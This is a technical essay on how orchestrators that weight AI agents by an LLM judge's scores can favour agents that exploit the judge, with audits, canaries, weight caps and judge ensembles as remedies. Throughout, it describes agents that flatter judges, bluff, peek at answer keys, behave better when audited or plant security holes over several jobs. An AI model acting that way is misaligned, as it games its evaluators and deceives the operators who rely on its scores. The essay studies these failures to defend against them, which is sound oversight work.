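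Ordinary testing is slow when failures are rare. *Importance sampling* speeds it up by drawing answers from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. Suppose an agent fails once in 20,000 runs and the altered version fails once in ten. A thousand runs of the altered version would produce about 100 failures, while a thousand ordinary runs would probably produce none. To estimate the original failure rate, the tester weights each failure by its original probability divided by its altered probability, a ratio that averages 1/2,000 here. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this method to one prompt at a time, and notes that the search may also show how a model reaches the failure.

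Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but periodically check its partly written answers and spend more of the sampling budget on those that seem to be heading toward a failure. They identify these answers using the model's internal representations, which an operator who rents models from other companies usually can't see.

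Both methods require the tester to define the failure in advance, and the results depend on which prompts the tester chooses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that hostile prompts or unfamiliar conditions can make catastrophic failures much more common. A simpler method may be enough for the database pool. The operator can give each agent 60,000 jobs on disposable copies of real databases, including some corrupted and badly labeled ones, and count how many copies it destroys.

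## Test whether the weights are following the scorer's errors

Auditing about 500 answers is usually enough to tell whether the weights in a pool of ten agents are shifting toward a flatterer. The judge's error about the flatterer shows up in an ordinary sample of tasks, but a failure that happens once in 5,000 jobs probably would not.

### The audit, step by step

1. Draw a random sample of tasks whose scores have not yet affected the weights.
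2. Run every agent on every sampled task, and have the usual scorer grade the answers.
3. Measure the true value of each answer by a route the scorer doesn't share, such as hidden tests, an answer key, or experts who see neither the scores nor the agents' names.
4. Subtract true value from score for each answer, and average the results for each agent. Call agent i's average error eᵢ.
5. Average these errors across the pool twice, once with the current weights and once with equal weights, and take the difference:

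added error = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ − (1/N) × Σ eᵢ

In the flatterer's pool, the average error under the current weights rises from 0.025 at the start to about 0.24 at round 1,000. Under equal weights it stays at 0.025, because the agents and the judge haven't changed. The difference, about 0.21, comes from the reweighting. Wahi recommends the same subtraction for any optimized system because it separates the scorer's original errors from those that optimization amplified.

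The operator should also use the same answers to compare average true value under both sets of weights, because an overrated agent can still be the best one available. In the flatterer's pool, average true value is 0.51 under the weights at round 1,000 and 0.68 under equal weights. But if the tenth agent scored 0.95 and had a true value of 0.80, giving it all the work would raise the average error by 0.135 and average true value by 0.09, compared with equal weights.

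### How many tasks to audit

The sample size depends on how much the errors vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the judge passes or fails each answer, and for a typical agent it wrongly passes one answer in ten and wrongly fails another one in ten. Each error is then +1, −1 or 0, and the standard deviation σ is about 0.45. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two agents' average errors, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

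15.7 × σ² / δ²

tasks per agent.

| Difference in score error | Tasks per agent | Answers to check in a pool of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51 | 510 |
| 0.10 | 318 | 3,180 |
| 0.05 | 1,270 | 12,700 |

Smaller differences take far more work to detect, but they do less damage. If the scorer's errors on two agents differ by 0.05 points, favoring the wrong agent loses at most 0.05 points per task. An operator who expects only 10,000 more tasks could lose at most 500 points this way, and might reasonably decide not to check 12,700 answers.

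The pool-wide comparison in step 5 is more sensitive than a comparison of two agents because it compares the flatterer with the average of nine others. With 51 tasks per agent, it would detect the flatterer's rise about 96% of the time. It would be as reliable at round 200, when the weights have added only 0.033 to the average error, as at round 1,000. This is because when the weights have moved less, the measured effect and its random variation shrink by the same proportion. An operator therefore need not wait for the flatterer to take over before running the audit.

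Giving every agent the same tasks also helps, because errors common to all of them cancel out. A correlation of 0.5 between two agents' errors would halve the numbers of tasks in the table. An operator who only wants to know about the current leader can check 51 of its answers and six from each of the other nine agents, for a total of 105 answers.

### False alarms

Several ordinary mistakes can make an honest pool look as if it were exploiting its scorer.

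- *A bad answer key.* Wahi describes an incident, reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), in which corrupted reference labels led an automatic optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. In an audit, such labels would make correct answers look overrated. Reference labels may also be less independent than they seem. That report tested judges on 54 code directories, and a model had supplied the labels for 39 of them.
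- *Old tasks.* Because of the winner's curse, auditing the tasks that set the weights would make the leader's luck look like a lasting bias.
- *Too many tests.* Testing ten agents separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Repeating a single test every week produces two or three a year. A second audit on new tasks will usually settle whether an alarm was real.

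### Misses

An audit fails most seriously when it shares the scorer's blind spot. If the experts enjoy flattery, they will overrate a flattering agent just as the judge does, and the audit will find no error. The audit needs both new tasks and new evaluators, which Wahi points out solve different problems. New tasks graded by the same judge can expose an agent that has memorized old cases, but not one whose tone always pleases that judge. A second evaluator can expose the tone but may miss the memorization if it grades the same old cases.

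Averaging across subjects can also hide an error. If the orchestrator keeps separate records for ten subjects and the judge overrates the flatterer by 0.25 in only one of them, the judge's average error across all ten is 0.025. Detecting that in a mixed sample would take about 5,100 tasks per agent, while 51 tasks from the affected subject would be enough. An operator who keeps a record for each subject should audit each one separately.

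A 51-task sample has a 1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 5,000 tasks. It can also miss problems with an agent that behaves better when it recognizes an audit, so the sampled tasks should look like all the others. Blended answers need a separate audit.

Wahi also describes a check for agents that have gained access to the answer key. The operator plants a few *canaries*, tasks whose reference answer is deliberately wrong, and leaves them out of the ordinary scores. An agent working honestly shouldn't produce the wrong answer, so one that passes a canary may have seen the key. A pass should be investigated but doesn't prove cheating, since a coincidence or a fault in the grading program could also explain it.

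### How much judges favor some agents

Language model judges overrate some agents more than others for reasons that have little to do with quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content, but only one used markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus how often it preferred the other.

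| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the formatted and plain pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. These preferences would be weaker if one answer were clearly better. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so an operator using a newer judge should measure its preference again. But an agent formats nearly all its answers the same way, so a judge's bias toward formatting accumulates in the agent's track record.

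Judges also favor models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers, producing 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so any same-family answer came from a larger or smaller model. An answer's share of wins was on average 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points. If one of ten equally good agents were related to the judge, a lead of 0.067 would give it half the work after about 330 rounds. Detecting an error of that size would take about 710 tasks per agent, if the standard deviation is again 0.45.

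A test for whether a judge favors its own model family needs to separate favoritism from answer quality. When Awuni and colleagues compared how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others, Qwen's judge had a bias of 0.160 and Yi's had almost none. But Qwen's answers were the best in the pool and Yi's the worst, so this comparison mostly measured quality. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gave a bias of 0.076 for both. For judges that grade their own answers, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) similarly recommends checking whether the judge prefers its own wrong answer more than it would prefer a similarly wrong answer from another model.

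Some scoring errors, such as a preference for the first answer, matter less than their size suggests. If the orchestrator presents answers in random order, this preference adds noise to every agent's record without favoring any agent. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but used newer judges and pairs of identical answers.

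### The Gemma 4 routing study

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about routing. Garg and Sagtani ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on 51,689 questions. One of the four, with its reasoning mode turned on, also served as the judge and graded all 206,756 answers. For two sets of multiple-choice questions, they also compared the chosen letter with an answer key. The table shows the share of answers that the judge gave full marks and the share that matched the key.

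| Model | General knowledge, judge | General knowledge, key | Medicine, judge | Medicine, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 26B | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

The judge underrated every model on general knowledge, the best model most. On medicine, it underrated the two small models and overrated the two large ones, which wrote confident, well-organized medical prose even when they chose the wrong answer. Averaging the two subjects would hide that the judge overrated the 31B model on medicine, because it underrated that model by far more on general knowledge.

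These figures are enough for step 5 of the audit. Sending all the medical questions to the 31B model, instead of splitting them equally among the four models, would raise the average score by 23.3 points and accuracy by 17.4, so about a quarter of the apparent gain would be score error. On general knowledge, the same change would raise the score by only 7.7 points but accuracy by 13.5. The judge ranked the four models in the right order in both subjects, so an orchestrator that ignored cost would have ended up with the best one.

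Some of the measured error came from a length limit rather than the judge's taste. The limit cut off 65% of the general-knowledge answers and 57% of the medical ones, and the judge often marked down the truncated answers. The comparison with the answer key also omits answers in which no letter could be found. Counting those as wrong would shrink the judge's error on the 2B model's general-knowledge answers from about −11 points to about −4. An auditor should therefore decide how to count unfinished answers before looking at the results.

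Garg and Sagtani then trained three routers (a logistic regression, a small neural network, and a fine-tuned language model) to predict the cheapest model that would get full marks from the judge. The 2B model was the right label for 79.3% of the 12,000 everyday instructions in the training set, and all three routers learned to send almost everything to it. This routing gave 39.2% accuracy on medical questions, compared with 83.3% for the 31B model.

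The paper's controls suggest that the router did this because one label was far more common than the others, not because it was exploiting a flawed scorer. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels did the same thing, since always guessing the most common label already gave 79.3% accuracy. When Garg and Sagtani made the rarer labels count for more in training, a router began to use all four models.

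The study argues that the judge's errors on general knowledge made the imbalance worse, but it measured those errors on exam questions, and the training set contained none. It puts the resulting loss at 13 to 17 percentage points, based on comparing the judge's and the answer key's estimates of what routing could gain, with an allowance for cut-off answers. Training a router on the answer key's labels would have tested the claim more directly. The study shows that judges' errors differ by model and subject, but it leaves open whether a router learns to follow them.

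### Selection from models that stay frozen

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared judges' verdicts with an answer key or tests that the judges never saw. In the main experiment, Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and kept its accuracy low by suppressing its written reasoning. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. A panel that passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it still passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the lowest.

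A pool of fixed agents could not develop such errors by itself, but an operator could still buy an agent whose developer had trained it against similar judges.

Zhou also found the effect without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged its own programs. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge approved and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points. The share that passed barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Judges from different model families also made many of the same mistakes. Three of them unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

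This experiment chose among answers, while a track record chooses among agents. Zhou's formula for the gap between verdicts and truth helps connect the two. If an agent is right a share v of the time, and the judge passes a share f of its wrong answers and fails a share m of its right ones, then

score error = (1 − v) × f − v × m

Weaker agents submit more wrong answers that the judge could pass by mistake. But as with randomly flipped grades, the ranking stays correct if f and m are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1. It can reverse only when f or m differs between agents.

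Those rates can differ even if the judge isn't biased toward any agent. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers and found that two-thirds of the judges' errors were accepting unfinished tasks as successes. Suppose one agent finishes 60% of its tasks and quietly stops early on the rest, and the judge accepts half of those unfinished tasks. Another agent finishes 70% and visibly crashes on the rest, which the judge accepts only 5% of the time. The first agent scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.715, even though the second finishes more tasks.

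An operator therefore can't check a judge on one agent's work and assume the result applies to the others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about successive versions of one agent. A supplier's update to the agent can change the judge's error rates even if the judge stays the same.

Zhou also tested a less laborious way to estimate true value. A judge that had to work out the answer itself but could see the agent's answer from the start passed 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, the same change narrowed the 16-candidate gap for a larger judge from 0.378 to 0.227, but widened it for the small one from 0.588 to 0.637. An operator could use such a judge to extend an audit of tasks with definite answers, after checking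 a sample of its verdicts by hand.

### Good correlation, poor choices

Operators often validate a judge by its overall correlation with trusted ratings, which can be a misleading guide to how well it picks the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many teams would accept, but choosing the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

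Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, and the judge could tell these prompts apart. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 scores, so 67% of comparisons between two answers were ties. Adding obviously bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers. Four other judges and a newer GPT model achieved between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement on a smaller sample.

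*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a similar weakness on fixed sets of candidate answers, where a judge's unconstrained scores gave roughly no improvement over a majority vote.

These results are less worrying for a track record than for best-of-n selection. Landesberg notes that overall measures can be suitable for ranking whole models across many prompts, which is what a track record does. Ties slow Hedge down but don't move its weights in the wrong direction, and random errors average out over a long record. The danger is a judge that consistently favors one agent. An operator who validates a judge should therefore report its error on each agent, which neither of Landesberg's correlations measures.

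### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have followed a live orchestrator that weights agents by track record over time while independently measuring the agents' true value. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) is the closest small example. In it, a team of agents earned credibility from a judge's grades. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini as judge often gave full marks to wrong solutions, which distorted the credibility scores and lowered the system's overall accuracy.

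*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence. Three judges from different companies graded answers from three models to 2,000 prompts and ranked the models in the same order. A router that learned from any one judge's scores did much better than random routing when scored by that judge. But the top two models' scores differed by only 0.012 or 0.013 under each judge, so a small preference shared by all three judges could have decided which model came first. The paper leaves the comparison with human preferences to future work.

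Studies of live systems have not filled the gap. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes an eight-week pilot with a quality audit, but the pilot did not assign traffic at random, so it gives limited evidence about causes. *RouteJudge* (2026) compares routers by users' votes, so it would count flattery that wins votes as a success. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ran an online router on real tasks for about 20 rounds, too few for a lead of 0.05 to matter.

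Researchers could run a direct test with ten agents whose versions stay fixed, using tasks whose answers people can check later, such as writing programs that must pass hidden tests. One agent would be a copy of another with an added instruction to flatter the user, so the researchers would know which agent the judge was likely to overrate. They would assign tasks at random to three orchestrators, one using Hedge on the judge's scores, one using Hedge on true value, and one keeping equal weights. Every hundred rounds, they would audit all ten agents on new tasks.

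If the pool behaved like the flatterer's, the loss of true value would be easy to detect by round 1,000. In one run, it would be enough to check about 130 answers from the orchestrator that used the judge's scores and about 130 from the one that kept equal weights. The researchers would need to repeat the run several times to average out luck.

Much of this testing doesn't require live traffic. If the agents are fixed, researchers could replay Hedge on a log that contains every agent's answer, the judge's score and the correct result. Garg and Sagtani's exam questions provide such a log, but the model the judge scores highest there is also the best one. A better log would contain answers from agents of similar quality but different styles. Researchers would still need live traffic to study agents that react to their weights, suppliers that update their models, and users whose ratings change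 as they get used to being flattered.

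## Limit the pressure and keep a guarantee that holds

A *weight cap* that limits each agent to a fifth of the work keeps true value in the flatterer's pool from falling below 0.66, however wrong the judge is and however long the system runs. Without the cap, Hedge moves true value toward 0.50. The cap requires no knowledge of the judge's errors. Other remedies need that knowledge, but they can lose less value when one agent really is better.

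### Cap each agent's share

With N agents, let no weight exceed c/N, and let hᵢ be the average harm agent i does per task, measured so that it is never negative. Then

system's harm = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ ≤ (c/N) × Σ hᵢ = c × (the pool's average harm)

This proof doesn't use the scores. In the flatterer's pool, an agent's harm is its shortfall from 0.70, which is 0.20 for the flatterer and zero for the rest. The average harm across the pool is 0.02, so with c = 2 the system loses at most 0.04 per task.

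The bound also limits harms the scorer doesn't detect. In the database pool, the agent that skips backups can do at most 200 of the first 1,000 jobs under this cap, so the chance of losing a database is at most 4%. Under plain Hedge, it does about 551 of them, and the chance is about 10%.

After each Hedge update, the program cuts any weight above the cap to the cap and divides the excess among the other agents in proportion to their weights. It should store these capped weights and update from them, because the flatterer then can't build a large lead. If an engineer repairs the judge after 1,000 rounds, the flatterer drops from 20% of the work to 10% within about 41 rounds. Without a cap, it would keep more than half of the work for another 140 rounds.

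Capped Hedge also guarantees a total score at most (ln c)/η + η × T/8 below that of the best mix the cap allows, because no allowed mix is more than ln c nats from equal weights. For c = 2, η = 0.1 and T = 1,000 rounds, that limit is 19.4 points. Plain Hedge's limit is 35.5 points, but it is measured against the best single agent, which is a harder comparison.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* (2016) apply the same idea to an AI system's actions. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, states that picking from the top 10% is guaranteed to cause at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the trusted distribution. In a pool of ten equally weighted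 agents, a quantilizer that picks from the top half gives a fifth of the work to each of the five highest scorers. Capped Hedge with c = 2 ends up with the same split if the scores are steady and distinct.

Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same cost limit achieves higher expected utility. A looser cap gives weaker protection, because if all the pool's harm comes from an agent that holds k times its equal share, the system does k times the average harm.

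### What a cap costs and where it fails

A cap limits good agents as much as bad ones. In the last column below, the flatterer is replaced with an agent whose score of 0.90 is accurate.

| c | Largest share | True value with the flatterer, at least | True value with the excellent agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

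With c = 2, the operator gives up 0.16 per task for as long as the excellent agent stays in the pool. A sensible compromise is to start with a low cap and raise it for an agent once an audit confirms its true value.

The cap works well when the operator can't tell whether the judge is biased. Over 1,000 rounds, capped Hedge loses about 38 points if the judge overrates the flatterer and about 40 if the judge rates it correctly. Plain Hedge loses 110 in the first case and 22 in the second. No rule can keep both losses below 40, so a cap of 2 nearly minimizes the larger loss.

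The proof assumes that each agent's harm stays the same when its weight changes. If an agent starts cutting corners once it has 15% of the work, an average measured at equal weights is a poor guide to what it will do at 20%. A supplier can also get around the cap by entering the same model three times. Three copies of the flatterer could together do 60% of the work, so the cap should apply to each supplier, or to each underlying model.

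Harms that take several steps also weaken the bound. Suppose an agent can plant a security hole only if it gets three particular jobs in a row. At equal weights, each agent has a 10% share and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three. At 20%, the chance is 8 in 1,000, so doubling an agent's share multiplies the risk by eight. MIRI notes a related weakness: ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

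Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilizers to learners with false rewards. Their agent chooses at random among options whose observed reward passes a threshold. The operator must set that threshold in advance, and Everitt and colleagues left open how a learner could adjust it with experience.

A cap does not help when the whole pool is bad, because twice a large average harm is still large. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for correct answers. If all the agents fail together on a share β of the tasks, no router, vote or cascade that returns one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the tasks. Chen ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or about 5%.

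An operator can't determine β from how strongly pairs of agents' errors correlate, though operators often look at this. For example, suppose three agents each fail half the time, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails exactly when only one of the others does, the three never fail together. If it fails exactly when the others both succeed or both fail, all three fail together on a quarter of the tasks. Every pair is uncorrelated in both cases. An operator can estimate β directly by grading every agent on the same set of tasks before launch.

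### Slower updates and earlier stops

Lowering the learning rate mostly delays the flatterer's gains. At η = 0.01, the flatterer has 15.5% of the work after 1,000 rounds instead of 94%, but it reaches 94% after 10,000. The lower rate would delay an agent that deserved its lead just as long. A slow rate is therefore useful if the run will end soon or if someone will audit the pool before the flatterer takes over.

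A slow rate can help or hurt when the fault is temporary. The table gives total true regret when the judge overrates the flatterer until an engineer repairs the judge.

| Length of the fault | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rounds | 9 | 16 |
| 1,000 rounds | 139 | 42 |

In the short fault, the slow orchestrator gives the flatterer less extra work but takes much longer to remove it afterward. In the long fault, the reduction in extra work matters more than the slow removal.

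Freezing the weights holds the flatterer at whatever share it had, but it is an inefficient way to guarantee a limit under any scores. At η = 0.1, an agent that always scored 1 against rivals that scored 0 would pass 20% just after the eighth round. An operator who relied on stopping alone to match a cap of 2 would have to stop after that round, before the record was very informative.

Choosing a better time to stop requires some knowledge of true value, as in Khalaf and colleagues' calibration procedure. In 2024, Karwowski and colleagues proposed stopping while a bound on the scorer's error still guarantees improvement. For fixed agents, this means shifting work from one agent to another only if the score lead is larger than the largest plausible difference in their errors, so that true value can't fall. If that difference were 0.25, the flatterer's lead of 0.05 would count as a tie, but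 so would the excellent agent's lead of 0.20.

### Use the correlation between score and true value

If an operator knows how well scores track true value at the starting weights, they can calculate how far the weights can safely move. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a usable proxy as a score whose correlation r with true reward is positive under some *base policy*, the system's behavior before optimization. They define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy had.

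Their theorem measures movement by *chi-squared divergence*. For a pool, this is the sum of each agent's new weight squared divided by its starting weight, minus 1. Moving from equal weights to a single agent out of ten gives 9. In the pool's terms, the theorem is

(gain in true value)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in score)/σ_score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where the two σs are the standard deviations of true value and score across agents at the starting weights. The first term in the brackets rewards a higher score, and the second subtracts the most that imperfect correlation could be hiding.

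In the bug-fixing pool, where the overrated agent starts with 1% of the work, an initial audit would find r = 0.64. The operator could then compute the right side from scores and weights alone. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.0077 at about round 140, when the actual gain is 0.0089, almost the best the pool ever achieves. The guarantee reaches zero at round 208, just as true value returns to its starting level. The guarantee is this close to the actual gain because the pool has only three kinds of agent, and it would be looser in a more varied pool.

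In the flatterer's pool, r is −1, so the theorem gives no guarantee and the operator should leave the weights alone. In the bug-fixing pool, r is −0.35 when the starting weights are equal, so whether a score is usable at all can depend on the starting weights.

The operator has to compute r across the agents' averages on shared tasks. A correlation across all individual answers can be much higher, because judges can often tell easy questions from hard ones, as Landesberg found. The flatterer's judge could show a strong positive correlation across individual answers while ranking the agents backward.

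Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it penalizes large increases more heavily. When an option becomes more common by some factor, chi-squared grows with that factor, while KL grows only with its logarithm. A weight cap also limits chi-squared. If all agents start with equal weight, capping each at c times that weight keeps chi-squared at or below c − 1.

They tested such limits by training policies in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the score was average speed, and a policy trained without a limit made self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow. In a language model experiment, true reward, measured by a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a limit. It rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty, so having a limit mattered far more than which one was used. The theorem lets an operator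 detect a guaranteed improvement and otherwise change nothing, but it doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists.

### Add judges

Averaging several judges removes the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the benefit as an effective number of judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to 2.

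Real panels are not much better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, counting the majority answer from 100 people as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time.

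Choosing judges with a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text. On the errors that one decision model was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. The expected rate would have been 50.3% if the judges' errors were independent.

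Judges' random errors on single answers average out as a track record grows, so the correlation that matters is between their *average* errors on each agent. If all nine judges like flattery equally, the panel overrates the flatterer by 0.25, just as one judge does.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If an answer's true value rises by any amount and every judge's error on it falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between judges. A panel therefore can't distinguish the flatterer's two worlds, just as a single judge can't, and agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always.

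Detecting errors that the judges share requires a check from outside the panel, and that check has its own errors. If those errors average zero for every agent, one check is enough to estimate how much the panel overrates each agent. Measuring how strongly the judges' errors vary together is harder, because noise in the check enters every judge's measured error and looks exactly like an error they share.

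Afrin and Shihab solve this with two checks whose noise is independent. For each answer, the auditor multiplies the judge's error according to the first check by its error according to the second. Averaged over many answers, the checks' noise cancels and the judge's own error remains. The checks should work differently. For example, one could be a test suite and the other a separate judge.

This is hard to do well. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems and got a guarantee that was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended prompts, two held-out judges from different families had a correlation of −0.21, so they can't both have been good checks.

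A panel of judges still helps somewhat. In a best-of-n test on the mathematics problems, a panel of five overrated the chosen answer less than single judges did and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. No weighting of the judges did measurably better than a plain average.

### Correct a known bias, then see who wins next

An operator who believes a judge favors long answers can subtract a penalty for length, but this can introduce errors if the judge doesn't have that bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in cheap ones and none in the most capable ones. It also shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. The operator can test for the bias with a few trusted labels or by having the judge grade the same content presented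 in different ways.

Even a justified correction can replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and added a length penalty. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left both near their original levels. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so the damage wouldn't have shown up on a multiple-choice test.

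Reweighting can do the same thing with fixed agents. Suppose a bluffer replaces one honest agent in the flatterer's pool. The bluffer states guesses as facts, scores 0.73 and has a true value of 0.40. While the flatterer scores 0.75, weight shifts to it and the pool's true value moves toward 0.50. If the operator corrects the judge's bias toward flattery, the flatterer's score drops to 0.50, weight shifts to the bluffer, and the pool's true value moves toward 0.40.

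Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from a substitution, even if the test includes every answer's true reward. The same correction can succeed or fail depending on the model that training starts from, and such a test doesn't account for that model. Measuring quality and the other suspect traits on the answers that optimization produces does distinguish the two outcomes. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to make this distinction.

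When the pool of agents is fixed, an audit of every agent covers every answer source the orchestrator could choose, so the operator can calculate the result of a correction before making it. In the example, the bluffer has the highest corrected score, and its audited true value is 0.40. This calculation fails if agents react to their weights or a model merges their answers. In those cases, the operator needs a new audit of the corrected system.

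### Put audits into the record

An audit shows whether the weights are following the scorer's errors, and its results can also correct them. If the operator audits each task with probability p, the corrected score is

judge's score + (true value − judge's score)/p

on audited tasks, and simply the judge's score on the rest. As in Exp3, the division makes up for the missing results. The flatterer's corrected scores average 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, its true value, and the same would happen with any other judge. A good judge only makes the corrections smaller and the average less noisy.

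The noise can be large. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 and p is 5%, each corrected score has a standard deviation of about 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hedge then needs a much lower learning rate.

A simpler design ignores the judge and runs Hedge on the true values alone, leaving the weights unchanged between audits. If the operator audits m of T tasks on average, chosen at random, and checks every agent's answer each time, expected true regret is at most

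T × √(ln N / (2 × m))

For 100,000 tasks and 1,000 audits, that guarantee limits the loss to about 3,400 points, or 0.034 per task, however bad the judge is. The flatterer's pool would actually lose about 80 points, while running Hedge on the judge's scores would lose about 19,900. The audits require checking 10,000 answers.

Two results suggest how to get more from each check. *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) studies a version of Hedge that requests only some labels, and shows that each skipped round adds at most a small tolerance to the usual limit. In a pool of ten agents, the obvious tasks to skip are those on which all ten agree, since checking them can't change the ranking. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query also reveals the best option before the system acts. With k queries, regret grows as T² × ln N/k², which falls quickly once queries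 are frequent.

Targeted audits can also save work, but the operator has to correct for the targeting. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are routine and right 90% of the time, and the rest are doubtful and right 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%. If people check 5% of the routine answers and half of the doubtful ones, the checked answers are right only 54% of the time. The operator can correct this by dividing each checked result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by its probability of being audited, adding these up, and dividing by the total number of answers, including unchecked ones. On average, this gives 80%.

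*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this correction the estimate can stay wrong even with unlimited audits. Their method sends more audits to the systems and cases where the judge is least reliable. In a customer-support test, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials with 90% lower audit costs.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the operator watch the estimate and stop as soon as it is precise enough, without invalidating the result. On data from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow an average to a range 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. The guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, but every item must have a known, nonzero chance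 of being audited. An operator who never checks the answers the judge is sure about would miss the flatterer, which wins with those answers.

A judge can't replace most of this checking if it is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that in this case no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

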